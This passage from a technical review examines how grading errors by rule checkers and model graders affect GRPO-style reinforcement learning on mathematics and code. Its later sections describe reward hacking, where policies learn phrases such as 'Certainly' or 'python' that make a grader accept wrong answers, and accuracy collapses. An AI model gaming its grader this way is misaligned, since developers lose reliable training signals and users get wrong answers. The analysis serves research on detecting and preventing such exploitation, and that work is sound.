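Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If nearly all of them contained a boxed answer, the rules accepted about 774,000. If those were all correct, adding the 87,000 correct answers that the rules rejected gives 861,000 correct answers, and the rules' false-negative rate was roughly 10% (87,000/861,000). The rate would be somewhat higher if many responses had no boxed answer, because the researchers excluded those.

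The share of rejections that are mistakes depends heavily on how often the policy answers correctly. The table below shows this for 1,000 responses from three policies, graded by a rule checker that rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one.

| Policy's accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Mistaken share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 800 | 2% |
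| 50% | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 86% | 86 | 140 | 38% |

The checker is the same in each row. As the policy improves, it produces fewer wrong answers, so a larger share of the checker's rejections are mistakes. The misreading also appears in the opening figure of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, which gives 38% as a false-negative rate, although the paper's text describes the number correctly.

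Xu and colleagues also used their two judges to re-mark the rollouts from training runs on 5,000 problems. On average, about 20% of all rollouts were correct answers that the rules had rejected. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B had produced at least one such rollout on 46.7% of the problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had done so on 50.5%. At one early point, the rules found no correct rollout for about half of the problems, while the judges found none for only 35%.

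These problems were not typical, however, because the researchers had chosen ones on which a distilled DeepSeek model succeeded in only one of four attempts. If a rule-based checker was used to judge success, the selection would have favoured problems whose answers the checker cannot parse, since such problems look harder than they are. The 20% figure should not be applied to a training set chosen in another way.

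### A model grader that did worse than the rules

The MATH-500 experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* had the opposite result. The rule checker made 52 errors, all false negatives, while the model grader made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. These counts imply that the rules were right in between 83% and 100% of the disagreements.

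The model did especially badly on answers that only it accepted. These include all 168 false positives and at most 52 correct answers, so it was right about no more than 24% of them. The corresponding figure for o3 was 93%.

An appendix gives the error counts but doesn't explain who decided which answers were correct. It also prints two example records, each with verdicts from the rule checker, the model grader and Math-Verify. In the example about seven islands, only Math-Verify accepted the answer, and the paper counts it as correct, so Math-Verify probably supplied the labels. If so, any correct answer that Math-Verify missed would count as a false positive when the model grader accepted it. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify missed about 5% of correct answers on MATH, which might account for about 15 of the 168 false positives.

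The paper reports these errors as 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, but both are shares of all 500 answers. If $N$ of the answers were correct, Youden's J is

$$J = 1 - \frac{81}{N} - \frac{168}{500 - N}$$

The grader's J is at most 0.035, whatever the value of $N$. A grader with a J of zero accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, so this grader's verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct. The policy scored 52.0% on MATH-500 before training. If the same share of these 500 answers were correct, the grader accepted about 69% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

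The grader's small size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The appendix doesn't name the model, but the paper's main grader is TinyV, a small model that made few errors when the researchers calibrated it on rejected answers. The grader's input may matter more. The paper says its model grader receives the problem and the policy's solution, but doesn't mention the reference answer. Without a reference, the grader would have to solve the problem itself, and even Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell 17 points when Yan and colleagues removed the reference.

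The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning, and it may also have written many answers that are easy for rules to reject but confusing for a model. In the paper's example of a false positive, the problem is to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. The policy copied the series incorrectly and then repeatedly printed empty boxes. The rules rejected this response because it contained no answer, but the model accepted it. If many of the 168 false positives were like this one, the result mostly reflects the weakness to empty answers that Huang and colleagues found in generative graders.

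### Do disputed answers show that models are too lenient?

To study answers that are hard to grade, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, collected over 1.3 million responses from 53 models and filtered them. Three Qwen2.5 models graded every response without writing out any reasoning, and Math-Verify also graded the responses from three mathematics datasets. The researchers discarded any response on which all the graders agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the remaining responses several times, with reasoning and with different prompts, and the researchers removed those on which its verdicts were consistent.

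After further cleaning, people labelled about 5,000 of the responses that were still in dispute, and most of these responses were wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that model judges may tend towards false positives, and Gupta and Joshi repeat this inference in their survey.

That doesn't follow unless we know how many of the original responses were wrong. Suppose the graders are equally inconsistent on correct and wrong answers, giving inconsistent verdicts on 5% of each. If 70% of the responses are wrong, 70% of the disputed ones will be wrong too. Many of the responses in this study were to very hard problems, including olympiad questions and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so a large majority of wrong answers would not be surprising.

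The study also provides little evidence about how rule-based checkers compare with model graders. It used Math-Verify only in the first stage, and only on some of the data. By the second stage, the disagreements were between DeepSeek-V3's own judgments under different prompts.

The paper's test results suggest that the models were too strict on mathematical formulas. After removing near-duplicates among the wrong answers, Liu and colleagues kept 2,817 responses as a test set, about 340 of which had formulas as answers. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that CompassVerifier-32B, the best grader in the study, correctly accepted 86 of these formulas, so at least 86 were correct. GPT-4o correctly accepted only about 7, and at least 79 of its 113 errors on formulas were rejections of correct answers.

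GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did better but still missed most of the correct formulas. All of these graders had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which must make it much harder to tell whether two long, different-looking expressions are equal. The scores therefore don't show how the same models would do if they could reason, as o3 did in Meta's study.

Grading conventions explain some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues' annotators marked an unsimplified formula wrong if the problem asked for the simplest form, even if it equaled the reference. Meta's annotators judged only whether two expressions were the same mathematical object. A grader that accepted such a formula would have been counted wrong in the first study and right in the second.

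Gupta and Joshi also give a counterexample to the idea that models generally accept too much. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may have been unusually easy to spot. The survey concludes that whether a grader accepts or rejects too much depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model.

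### Reconciling the results

The studies are easier to compare by how often the model is right when it accepts an answer that the rule-based checker rejects. Huang and colleagues measured this as precision on the answers Math-Verify had rejected.

| Model grader | Answers graded | Right when only the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Grok-3-mini, both accepting | Big-Math problems | 99.5% |
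| o3 | Sets, matrices, functions and similar | 93% |
| general-verifier | Four mathematics datasets | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Four mathematics datasets | 66% |
| Unnamed model grader | MATH-500 | At most 24% |

When a model accepts an answer that the rule rejected, it is more likely to be right if it is a stronger grader, and requiring two models to agree improves the odds further. But the odds also depend on how many of the rejected answers were correct, which varies with the type of answer. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 rule rejections and accepts 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. If 385 of the rejected answers are correct, as in the *TinyV* audit, the model accepts about 347 correct answers and 31 wrong ones, so 92% of its acceptances are right. If only 50 are correct, as might happen with short numerical answers and a weak policy, a model with the same acceptance rates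 accepts 45 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones, so slightly less than half of its acceptances are right.

The same reasoning applies when only the rules accept an answer. Suppose the rules accept 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and a model rejects all 10. If it also rejects 5% of the 990 correct answers, only 10 of its roughly 60 rejections will be right. For 95% of its rejections to be right, as o3's were, it could reject no more than about one correct answer in 2,000, unless the rules were accepting many more wrong answers. It is quite plausible that they were for matrices and piecewise functions, which are harder to parse than numbers. On the MATH-500 answers, the rules made no false positives, so the model was wrong every time it rejected an answer they had accepted.

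The way each study selected its disagreements limits what it could find. Xu and colleagues examined only answers that the rules rejected, so their audit could not have found any that the rules wrongly accepted. Liu and colleagues discarded everything that their graders agreed on, including any shared mistakes. Meta's researchers sampled 100 disagreements in each direction, so their sample could not show which direction was more common. If they had also counted the disagreements in each direction before sampling, their human labels would have been enough to estimate how many more errors Math-Verify made than o3 over the whole benchmark.

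## How grading errors enter the policy update

In GRPO, a wrong verdict on one rollout changes the advantages of all the other rollouts in the group as well as its own. The size of the change depends on how many rollouts the grader accepted.

### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for a problem and two of them are correct. The table gives the advantages when every verdict is right and after one error of each kind.

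| Verdicts | Accepted rollouts | Rejected rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 2 correct: +1.73 | 6 wrong: −0.58 |
| One correct answer rejected | 1 correct: +2.65 | 1 correct, 6 wrong: −0.38 |
| One wrong answer accepted | 2 correct, 1 wrong: +1.29 | 5 wrong: −0.77 |

When rewards take only two values, the advantage of an accepted rollout is the square root of the ratio of rejected to accepted rollouts in its group (*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, 2026). In a group of eight with two correct rollouts, accurate verdicts give √(6/2), or 1.73. Some training code, including that of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), divides by the sample standard deviation instead of the population standard deviation, which makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller.

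After the false negative, the update pushes the policy away from the rejected correct answer as strongly as from the six wrong ones, and towards the other correct answer more strongly than it would without the error. After the false positive, the accepted wrong answer gets the same credit as the two correct ones, and all three get less than a correct answer would without the error.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the reward part of the update for one problem is

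$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of accepted rollouts out of $G$. The score of a rollout is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely, and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average scores of the accepted and the rejected rollouts. The formula makes it possible to compare the two errors. If the misjudged rollout is typical of its kind, the useful push, from wrong answers towards correct ones, falls to 65% of its proper size after the false negative and to 75% after the false positive.

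Grading errors matter more when correct answers are rarer. If only one of the eight answers is correct and the grader rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and, as Xin points out, only the penalty for drifting from the starting model still contributes a gradient. If all eight answers are wrong and the grader accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the group has no correct answer to offset it. For a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time, about a third of groups contain a correct answer. If the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, the only accepted answers would be wrong in another tenth of groups.

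Unanimous groups are common even without grading errors. Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded success rates on the Big-Math problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups, so a checker that can't parse any correct answer to a problem in effect removes that problem from training.

### Random errors shrink the signal

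The group example follows individual errors. Over many groups, what matters is the average reward that each kind of answer receives. If errors are random, the reasoning behind the Rogan–Gladen correction gives this average for both correct answers ($r^*=1$) and wrong ones ($r^*=0$):

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

If the policy solves the problem with probability $p$, the average paid reward is $\rho^+ + Jp$. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which in a large group leaves

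$$(\rho^+ + J\,r^*) - (\rho^+ + Jp) = J\,(r^* - p).$$

The constant $\rho^+$ cancels, so each answer's advantage is its correct value multiplied by Youden's J. In the earlier batch of 1,000 rollouts, J was 0.89 for the rules and 0.94 for the model, so advantages would be 89% and 94% of their correct size, even though the rules erred mostly by rejecting correct answers and the model by accepting wrong ones.

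*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* assumes that the two error rates are the same for every problem and response, that the verdict depends on nothing else about the response once correctness is given, and that J is positive. The paper proves that subtracting the average of a finite group keeps the expected direction of the update and multiplies its size by $1 - 1/G$, or 7/8 for groups of eight. The factor is the same for a perfect grader.

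*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the first assumption by letting the error rates vary between problems. Each problem then has its own J, and a problem with a low J counts for less. If a checker has a J of 0.95 on integers and 0.5 on matrices, the policy learns from matrix problems at about half the rate, but on average it still learns the right thing from them.

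Errors may also cluster within groups, and Xin warns that correction methods often assume they don't. If the update doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it is linear in the rewards, so clustering doesn't change the average update as long as it is unrelated to the content of the responses. Clustering still makes individual updates vary more.

A developer who knows J can compensate by raising the learning rate. This restores the average step but also magnifies the random part of each update, so the updates are still noisier than they would be with an accurate grader.

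### What the standard deviation changes

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the factor is exactly J for Dr. GRPO, a version of the method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For GRPO itself they derive the factor

$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward on the problem and $\tilde{\sigma}$ that of the paid reward. This factor is the correlation between the paid reward and the true one, so it can never exceed 1. The table gives its value for two graders that both have a J of 0.9, on problems that the policy solves 5%, 50% and 95% of the time.

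| Grader | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10% of correct answers | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With GRPO, two graders with the same J can give quite different signals. On a hard problem, an accurate grader accepts few rollouts, and dividing by the small standard deviation of the rewards gives each of them a large advantage. False positives make acceptance more common, which raises the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.35 in this example and shrinks the advantage of the correct answers. On an easy problem, false negatives have the same effect by making rejection more common. Because the size of the effect differs between problems, changing the learning rate can't fully compensate for it.

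False positives should therefore harm a weak policy more than false negatives do, and the reverse should hold for a strong policy. Generative graders that accept wrong answers are a particular risk early in training on hard problems, while brittle rule checkers that reject correct answers matter more later.

### Errors that depend on the response

The errors of real graders are mostly systematic. For a response $y$, let $\varepsilon(y)$ be the average paid reward minus the true reward. If $y$ is wrong, $\varepsilon(y)$ is the chance that the grader accepts it. If $y$ is correct, it is minus the chance that the grader rejects it. The average paid reward is then $p + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(y)]$, and its gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters, is

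$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[\tilde{r}] = \nabla p + \nabla \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(y)].$$

The first term is the update that an accurate grader would give. The second is

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon(y) - \bar{\varepsilon})\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$, $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the score from the group formula, and $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the average error over the policy's responses. This term makes a response more likely if the grader over-credits it by more than the average, and less likely if the grader over-credits it by less. An error that is the same for every response adds nothing.

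Random errors are a special case. If $\varepsilon$ is $\rho^+$ for wrong answers and $-\rho^-$ for correct ones, the average error is $\rho^+ - (\rho^+ + \rho^-)p$. Its gradient is $-(\rho^+ + \rho^-)\nabla p$, and adding $\nabla p$ gives $J\nabla p$, as before.

For any other pattern of errors, the update is $J\nabla p$ plus a remainder, with $J$ calculated from the error rates on the policy's current responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* writes the remainder as a covariance between the verdict and the score (the gradient of the response's log-probability) among responses that are equally correct. The paper suggests treating it as a warning sign when superficial features of a response predict the verdict well and also affect how likely the policy is to write that response, because the remainder may then be large.

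The angle problem is an example of a remainder that does little harm. Suppose 30% of the policy's rollouts give the correct angle in radians, 20% give it in degrees and 50% are wrong, and the checker accepts only radians. The average reward is 0.3, so before any division the advantages are +0.7 for radians and −0.3 for both degrees and wrong answers. J starts at 0.6 because the checker rejects 40% of the correct answers. But the policy soon writes fewer answers in degrees, so J rises towards 1 even though the checker hasn't changed.

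According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), the main difference between random and systematic errors is that random error rates stay constant throughout training, while systematic error rates can rise or fall. Systematic rates can change because the policy may learn to avoid responses that trigger false negatives or to produce responses that trigger false positives.

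### Choosing between two graders

The same reasoning shows what changes when a developer swaps a rule checker for a generative grader. Let $A_m$ and $A_r$ be the shares of the policy's rollouts that the model and the rules accept. Without division by the standard deviation, each grader moves the policy along the gradient of its own acceptance rate. The difference between the two expected updates is

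$$\nabla A_m - \nabla A_r = \nabla (A_m - A_r) = \nabla D,$$

where $D$ is the signed disagreement.

Only the rollouts on which the graders disagree contribute to this difference, because the others earn the same reward from both. In the batch of 1,000 rollouts, switching from the rules to the model makes the update favour the 80 answers that only the model accepted more strongly, and the 5 that only the rules accepted less strongly. Of those 80 answers, 50 were correct and 30 were wrong, so the switch reinforces some wrong answers along with the correct ones. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the other 915 rollouts also get slightly different advantages, because the two graders accept different shares of the answers.

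The size of the gap between the graders does not by itself determine how the updates differ. If one grader gave every response 0.1 more reward than the other, the signed disagreement would be 10 percentage points, but the updates would be identical. On a problem where the rule-based checker rejects every response and the generative grader accepts every response, the gap is 100 points, yet neither grader produces a gradient.

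Two graders can have a gap of zero and still train the policy differently. Opposite disagreements cancel in the total, but the graders' rewards still push the policy in different directions on those rollouts.

### Why a widening gap is ambiguous

A developer who trains with a generative grader can run a rule checker alongside it and plot the signed disagreement. If the gap grows, the obvious worry is that the policy has learned to exploit the model. But the gap depends on the policy's accuracy and on all four error rates:

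$$D = p\,(\rho^-_r - \rho^-_m) + (1-p)\,(\rho^+_m - \rho^+_r)$$

The subscripts $r$ and $m$ stand for the rules and the model. In the worked example, the gap was 7.5 points at an accuracy of 44.9%. Suppose that later in training the accuracy is 60% and the gap is 20 points. The model's false-positive rate may have risen from 5% to 35% because the policy has learned to exploit the model. Or the rules' false-negative rate may have risen from 11% to 31% because the policy now writes correct answers that the rules can't parse. Either change would produce the same curve. The gap can also widen when neither grader's error rates change. If accuracy in this example rose to 80%, the gap would grow to about 9 points because the rules would have more correct answers to reject.

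The harmless explanations are plausible. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Xin cites a study in which reward-driven training led one policy to use a single output format in more than 99% of its responses. If a policy settles on a format that the checker parses incorrectly, a gap between the two graders' scores could open quickly without any drop in the policy's accuracy.

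The effect of grading errors on the policy depends on which grader sets the reward. When the rule-based checker sets it, training discourages answers the checker can't parse, and the policy gains nothing by exploiting the generative grader's errors. A widening gap between the two graders' scores is then more likely to come from harder problems or better accuracy. When the generative grader sets the reward, the policy has no incentive to keep its answers parseable by the checker, and it can gain reward by exploiting the generative grader's errors.

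Adjudicating a small sample of the answers that only the model grader accepted would usually show why the gap widened. At the start, 62.5% of these answers were correct. After the gap widened to 20 points, about 89% would be correct if the rules were failing to parse correct answers, but only about a third if the policy were exploiting the model grader.

### Whether errors change the speed or the outcome

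These formulas describe a single update. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over many updates when errors are random. They treat each problem separately and use a mean-field model, which replaces the randomness of individual groups with averages and treats training as a smooth process.

In the simplest version, a response is either correct or wrong. The average paid rewards of the two kinds differ by J, so their average advantages differ by $J/\tilde{\sigma}$. The probability of a correct answer then changes at the rate

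$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde{\sigma}}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because the policy needs both correct and wrong responses to compare. The other appears because a given change in the parameters moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction.

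If J is above zero, $p$ rises towards 1 from any starting point other than 0. If J is zero, $p$ neither rises nor falls on average. If J is below zero, $p$ falls towards 0. The model grader in the MATH-500 test, whose J was at most 0.035, would be close to the zero case. Rad and colleagues (ICML 2026) summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. If $p$ is exactly 0, even a perfect grader can't help, because the policy never produces a correct answer to reward.

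Rad and colleagues say that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. (Their printed formula for the ratio of speeds inverts J, but both their equation for $p$ and the rest of their text imply that a lower J means slower learning.) The doubling is a simplification, since $\tilde{\sigma}$ also depends on the errors. According to their equation, if a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, going from 90% to 99% accuracy takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect grader, even though J is 0.9. Going from 1% to 10% takes only about 6% longer. If the grader instead accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, going from 1% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long, and going from 90% to 99% takes about 6% longer.

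The equation also explains why false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J in the paper's code experiments. The policies there solved fewer than a quarter of the problems, and the equation predicts that false positives do more harm at such low accuracy. The paper instead links the finding to a result about the last stage of learning, where the error shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives but only $1/t$ with them. That result implies that false negatives do more harm, which is the opposite of what the experiments found.

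The fuller version of the theory allows several correct approaches. Unless there is a tie, the correct approach that starts out most likely eventually displaces the other correct ones, while the probability of wrong approaches spreads evenly among them. A policy can thus settle on one style of answer even when the grader's scores don't depend on style.

### The effect of a drift penalty

When training includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model, grading errors affect the final accuracy as well as the speed of training. Rad and colleagues find that accuracy then settles at one intermediate value instead of going to 0 or 1. This value is above the starting model's accuracy if J is positive and equal to it if J is zero. If J is negative, the penalty can prevent a total collapse, but accuracy still ends below the starting model's.

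El Mansouri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for positive J by a different route, and prove that errors always lower the final accuracy. In their model, training stops improving when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model's accuracy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $p_0$ at 20% and $\beta$ at 1, a perfect grader leads to an accuracy of 68%, and one that misjudges a quarter of correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones leads to 41%.

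This large loss depends on an unusually strong penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, both graders lead to more than 99.99% accuracy, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* trained with $\beta$ at only 0.001. The formula also assumes that each round of training finds the best policy for its objective. When a real run with a weak penalty and a noisy grader ends at a lower accuracy, the more likely reason is that training stopped before the accuracy had caught up.

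### Where a high J can mislead

The result that errors affect only the speed of learning assumes that the errors are random. Suppose on a hard problem 0.5% of the policy's responses are correct, 1% are wrong but contain a phrase that always makes the grader accept them, and the other 98.5% are wrong and are rejected. The grader accepts every correct answer and about 1% of the wrong ones, so its J is 0.99. If its errors were random, the policy would learn to solve the problem almost as if the grader were perfect.

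But training rewards both kinds of accepted response equally. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. The theory of Rad and colleagues applies here if "accepted" replaces "correct". The more common kind of accepted response displaces the other, so the policy ends up writing the phrase and giving wrong answers. On an easier problem, where 30% of the responses were correct at the start, the policy would end up giving correct answers instead.

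A real policy uses the same parameters for every problem, which probably makes the effect worse. Because the phrase earns the reward on any problem, while each problem needs a different solution, a policy that learns to use the phrase on problems it can't solve may also start using it on problems it can solve.

As the phrase spreads, the false-positive rate rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0. When accuracy collapses under a grader that makes only false positives, the cause is the second term of the gradient, which rewards the phrase whether or not the answer is right. A negative J can't be the cause, because J can't fall below 0 if the grader never rejects a correct answer.

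Egashira and colleagues describe two possible outcomes when training rewards a habit that triggers grading errors. If the habit doesn't interfere with solving problems, accuracy reaches what they call a plateau, because the advantages vanish once almost every rollout earns the reward. Accuracy collapses if the habit does interfere, as the policy loses earlier abilities. A developer can't predict which outcome to expect from a J measured before training, since it doesn't show whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

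## Experiments that inject known grading errors

Researchers can test these predictions by corrupting some of the verdicts of a grader they trust and training a policy on the altered verdicts. They keep the originals, so they know both error rates and can track the policy's true accuracy throughout training. In such experiments, training has still worked despite surprisingly many random errors, but some systematic errors that were rare at the start have ruined it.

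### Flipping rewards at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for all four rollouts on a random share of them. With 40% of problems reversed, J is 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed only when 50% of problems were reversed, where J is zero.

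The flipped rewards lowered peak accuracy by only 3.8 points, even though a policy that is right 5% of the time would at first receive about 93% of its rewards for wrong answers. Another run in the same paper suggests that this policy needed little information from its grader. In that run, Lv and colleagues based the reward on a count of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that" and "let me check", and ignored the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Peak accuracy was 5.6 points higher than this with correct rewards and 1.8 points higher with flipped rewards. By this measure, the errors removed about two-thirds of the grader's contribution, although peak scores are too noisy to make that fraction exact.

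The tolerance also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the problems. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory of random errors predicts slow learning rather than a collapse. The researchers attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, since Llama did much worse than the Qwen models even with correct rewards.

### Whole groups or single rollouts

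Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole problems because they expected errors on single rollouts to do little more than slow training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compared the two kinds of error and found that errors on single rollouts did more harm. The researchers trained two models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and ran the tests to get the true reward. They flipped 10% of the results in four ways. The table gives the best score on 90 held-out problems, where the score is roughly the share of tests passed.

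| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result for a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all rollouts on a problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test of a single rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the rows with errors come from one or two runs, but both models show the same difference between errors that cover a group and errors that don't.

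The paper's algebra explains part of this result. Flipping every reward in a group from $r$ to $1 - r$ reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1 - 2p)$ times the correct one, so the update still has the correct direction on average as long as $p$ is below one half. Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts instead changes how the rollouts rank within the group.

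Groups in which every rollout should get the same reward probably account for much of the rest. Suppose all 16 rollouts on a problem pass. Flipping all 16 rewards leaves them equal, so every advantage stays at zero and the error has no effect. Flipping each reward independently with probability 10% produces at least one rejection 81% of the time. If only one rollout is rejected, that correct program gets an advantage of −3.9. As the policy improves, more groups consist entirely of passing rollouts.

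This may also reconcile the two papers. Lv and colleagues trained with PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of with the group's average. Under PPO, reversing the rewards on a problem that the policy always solves makes all of the policy's rollouts on that problem less likely.

With whole-group flips, Qwen3-8B's average score late in training was within 1 point of the error-free runs at every flip rate up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. At 40%, its best score was 8 points lower. The paper has only four runs at 20%, so the results at that rate are also compatible with a loss of almost 3 points.

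Real graders seldom make errors like the injected ones. A rule checker that can't parse an answer rejects the correct rollouts in a group, but it doesn't also accept all the wrong ones. The researchers also drew new errors each time a problem was repeated, so the policy would usually get the right reward on the next pass, whereas a rule checker that can't handle a certain form of answer misgrades it every time.

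### Which kind of error costs more

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with random grading errors at several values of J. As they had predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% when false negatives dominated and 14.6% when false positives did, compared with 20.8% without errors.

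*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML 2026) reports the opposite. When Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, their accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives.

Task difficulty could explain the conflict. The table gives the factor by which grading errors shrink the useful part of a GRPO update for two graders, each with a J of 0.6.

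| Grader | Policy right 20% of the time | Policy right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 40% of correct answers | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Accepts 40% of wrong answers | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The Python policies stayed far below 50% accuracy, where false positives do more damage. Small Qwen2.5 models can solve many GSM8K problems, so they may well have spent most of their training above 50%. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and the 1.4-point gap in the Python experiment is small. Training one model on easy and hard problems with the same injected errors would be a better test.

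The ICML study also tested whether more computing power could make up for a bad grader. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem brought sharply diminishing returns, and the accuracy gap persisted. The researchers present this as evidence against the "rate, not fate" prediction, but that prediction concerns the number of updates. Extra rollouts make each update less noisy but don't offset the factor in the table, so a policy that takes the same number of steps should still lag behind. The result does show that adding rollouts alone can't recover the lost accuracy.

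*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* includes 25 runs with different combinations of the two error rates, but they can't show which kind of error does more harm. The program decided once per group whether to reject all correct answers and, separately, whether to accept all wrong ones. If it did only one of these, every answer in the group got the same reward and the policy learned nothing from the group. If it did both, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a small effect of penalties for bad formatting. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to put precision first, but its current version says that the experiment can't support a general preference.

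The training set-up also affects how much grading errors reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that randomly flipping grades lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a drift penalty and a fixed number of epochs. Those experiments left out the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. A short test that restored the limit raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

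Correcting for grading errors works when they are random and the developer knows their rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* describes training runs on mathematics problems in which the grader accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. One correction applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each reward, and another rescales the update using only the false-negative rate. Both brought the Qwen and Llama models close to the results of error-free training, measured by whether any of eight attempts was correct. Egashira and colleagues point out that such a correction effectively changes the learning rate, which suggests that the uncorrected models were mainly learning more slowly.

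### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues studied what happens when a policy can learn to trigger or avoid the grading errors. They needed a task with a perfect grader, so they used sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated the sums and their answers, so the policy got new problems at every step. They set the difficulty so that the policies began at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with correct rewards. The main runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

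The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training with each kind of error.

| Grader's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
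| Rejects responses with a displayed LaTeX formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects responses without one | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the reference | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

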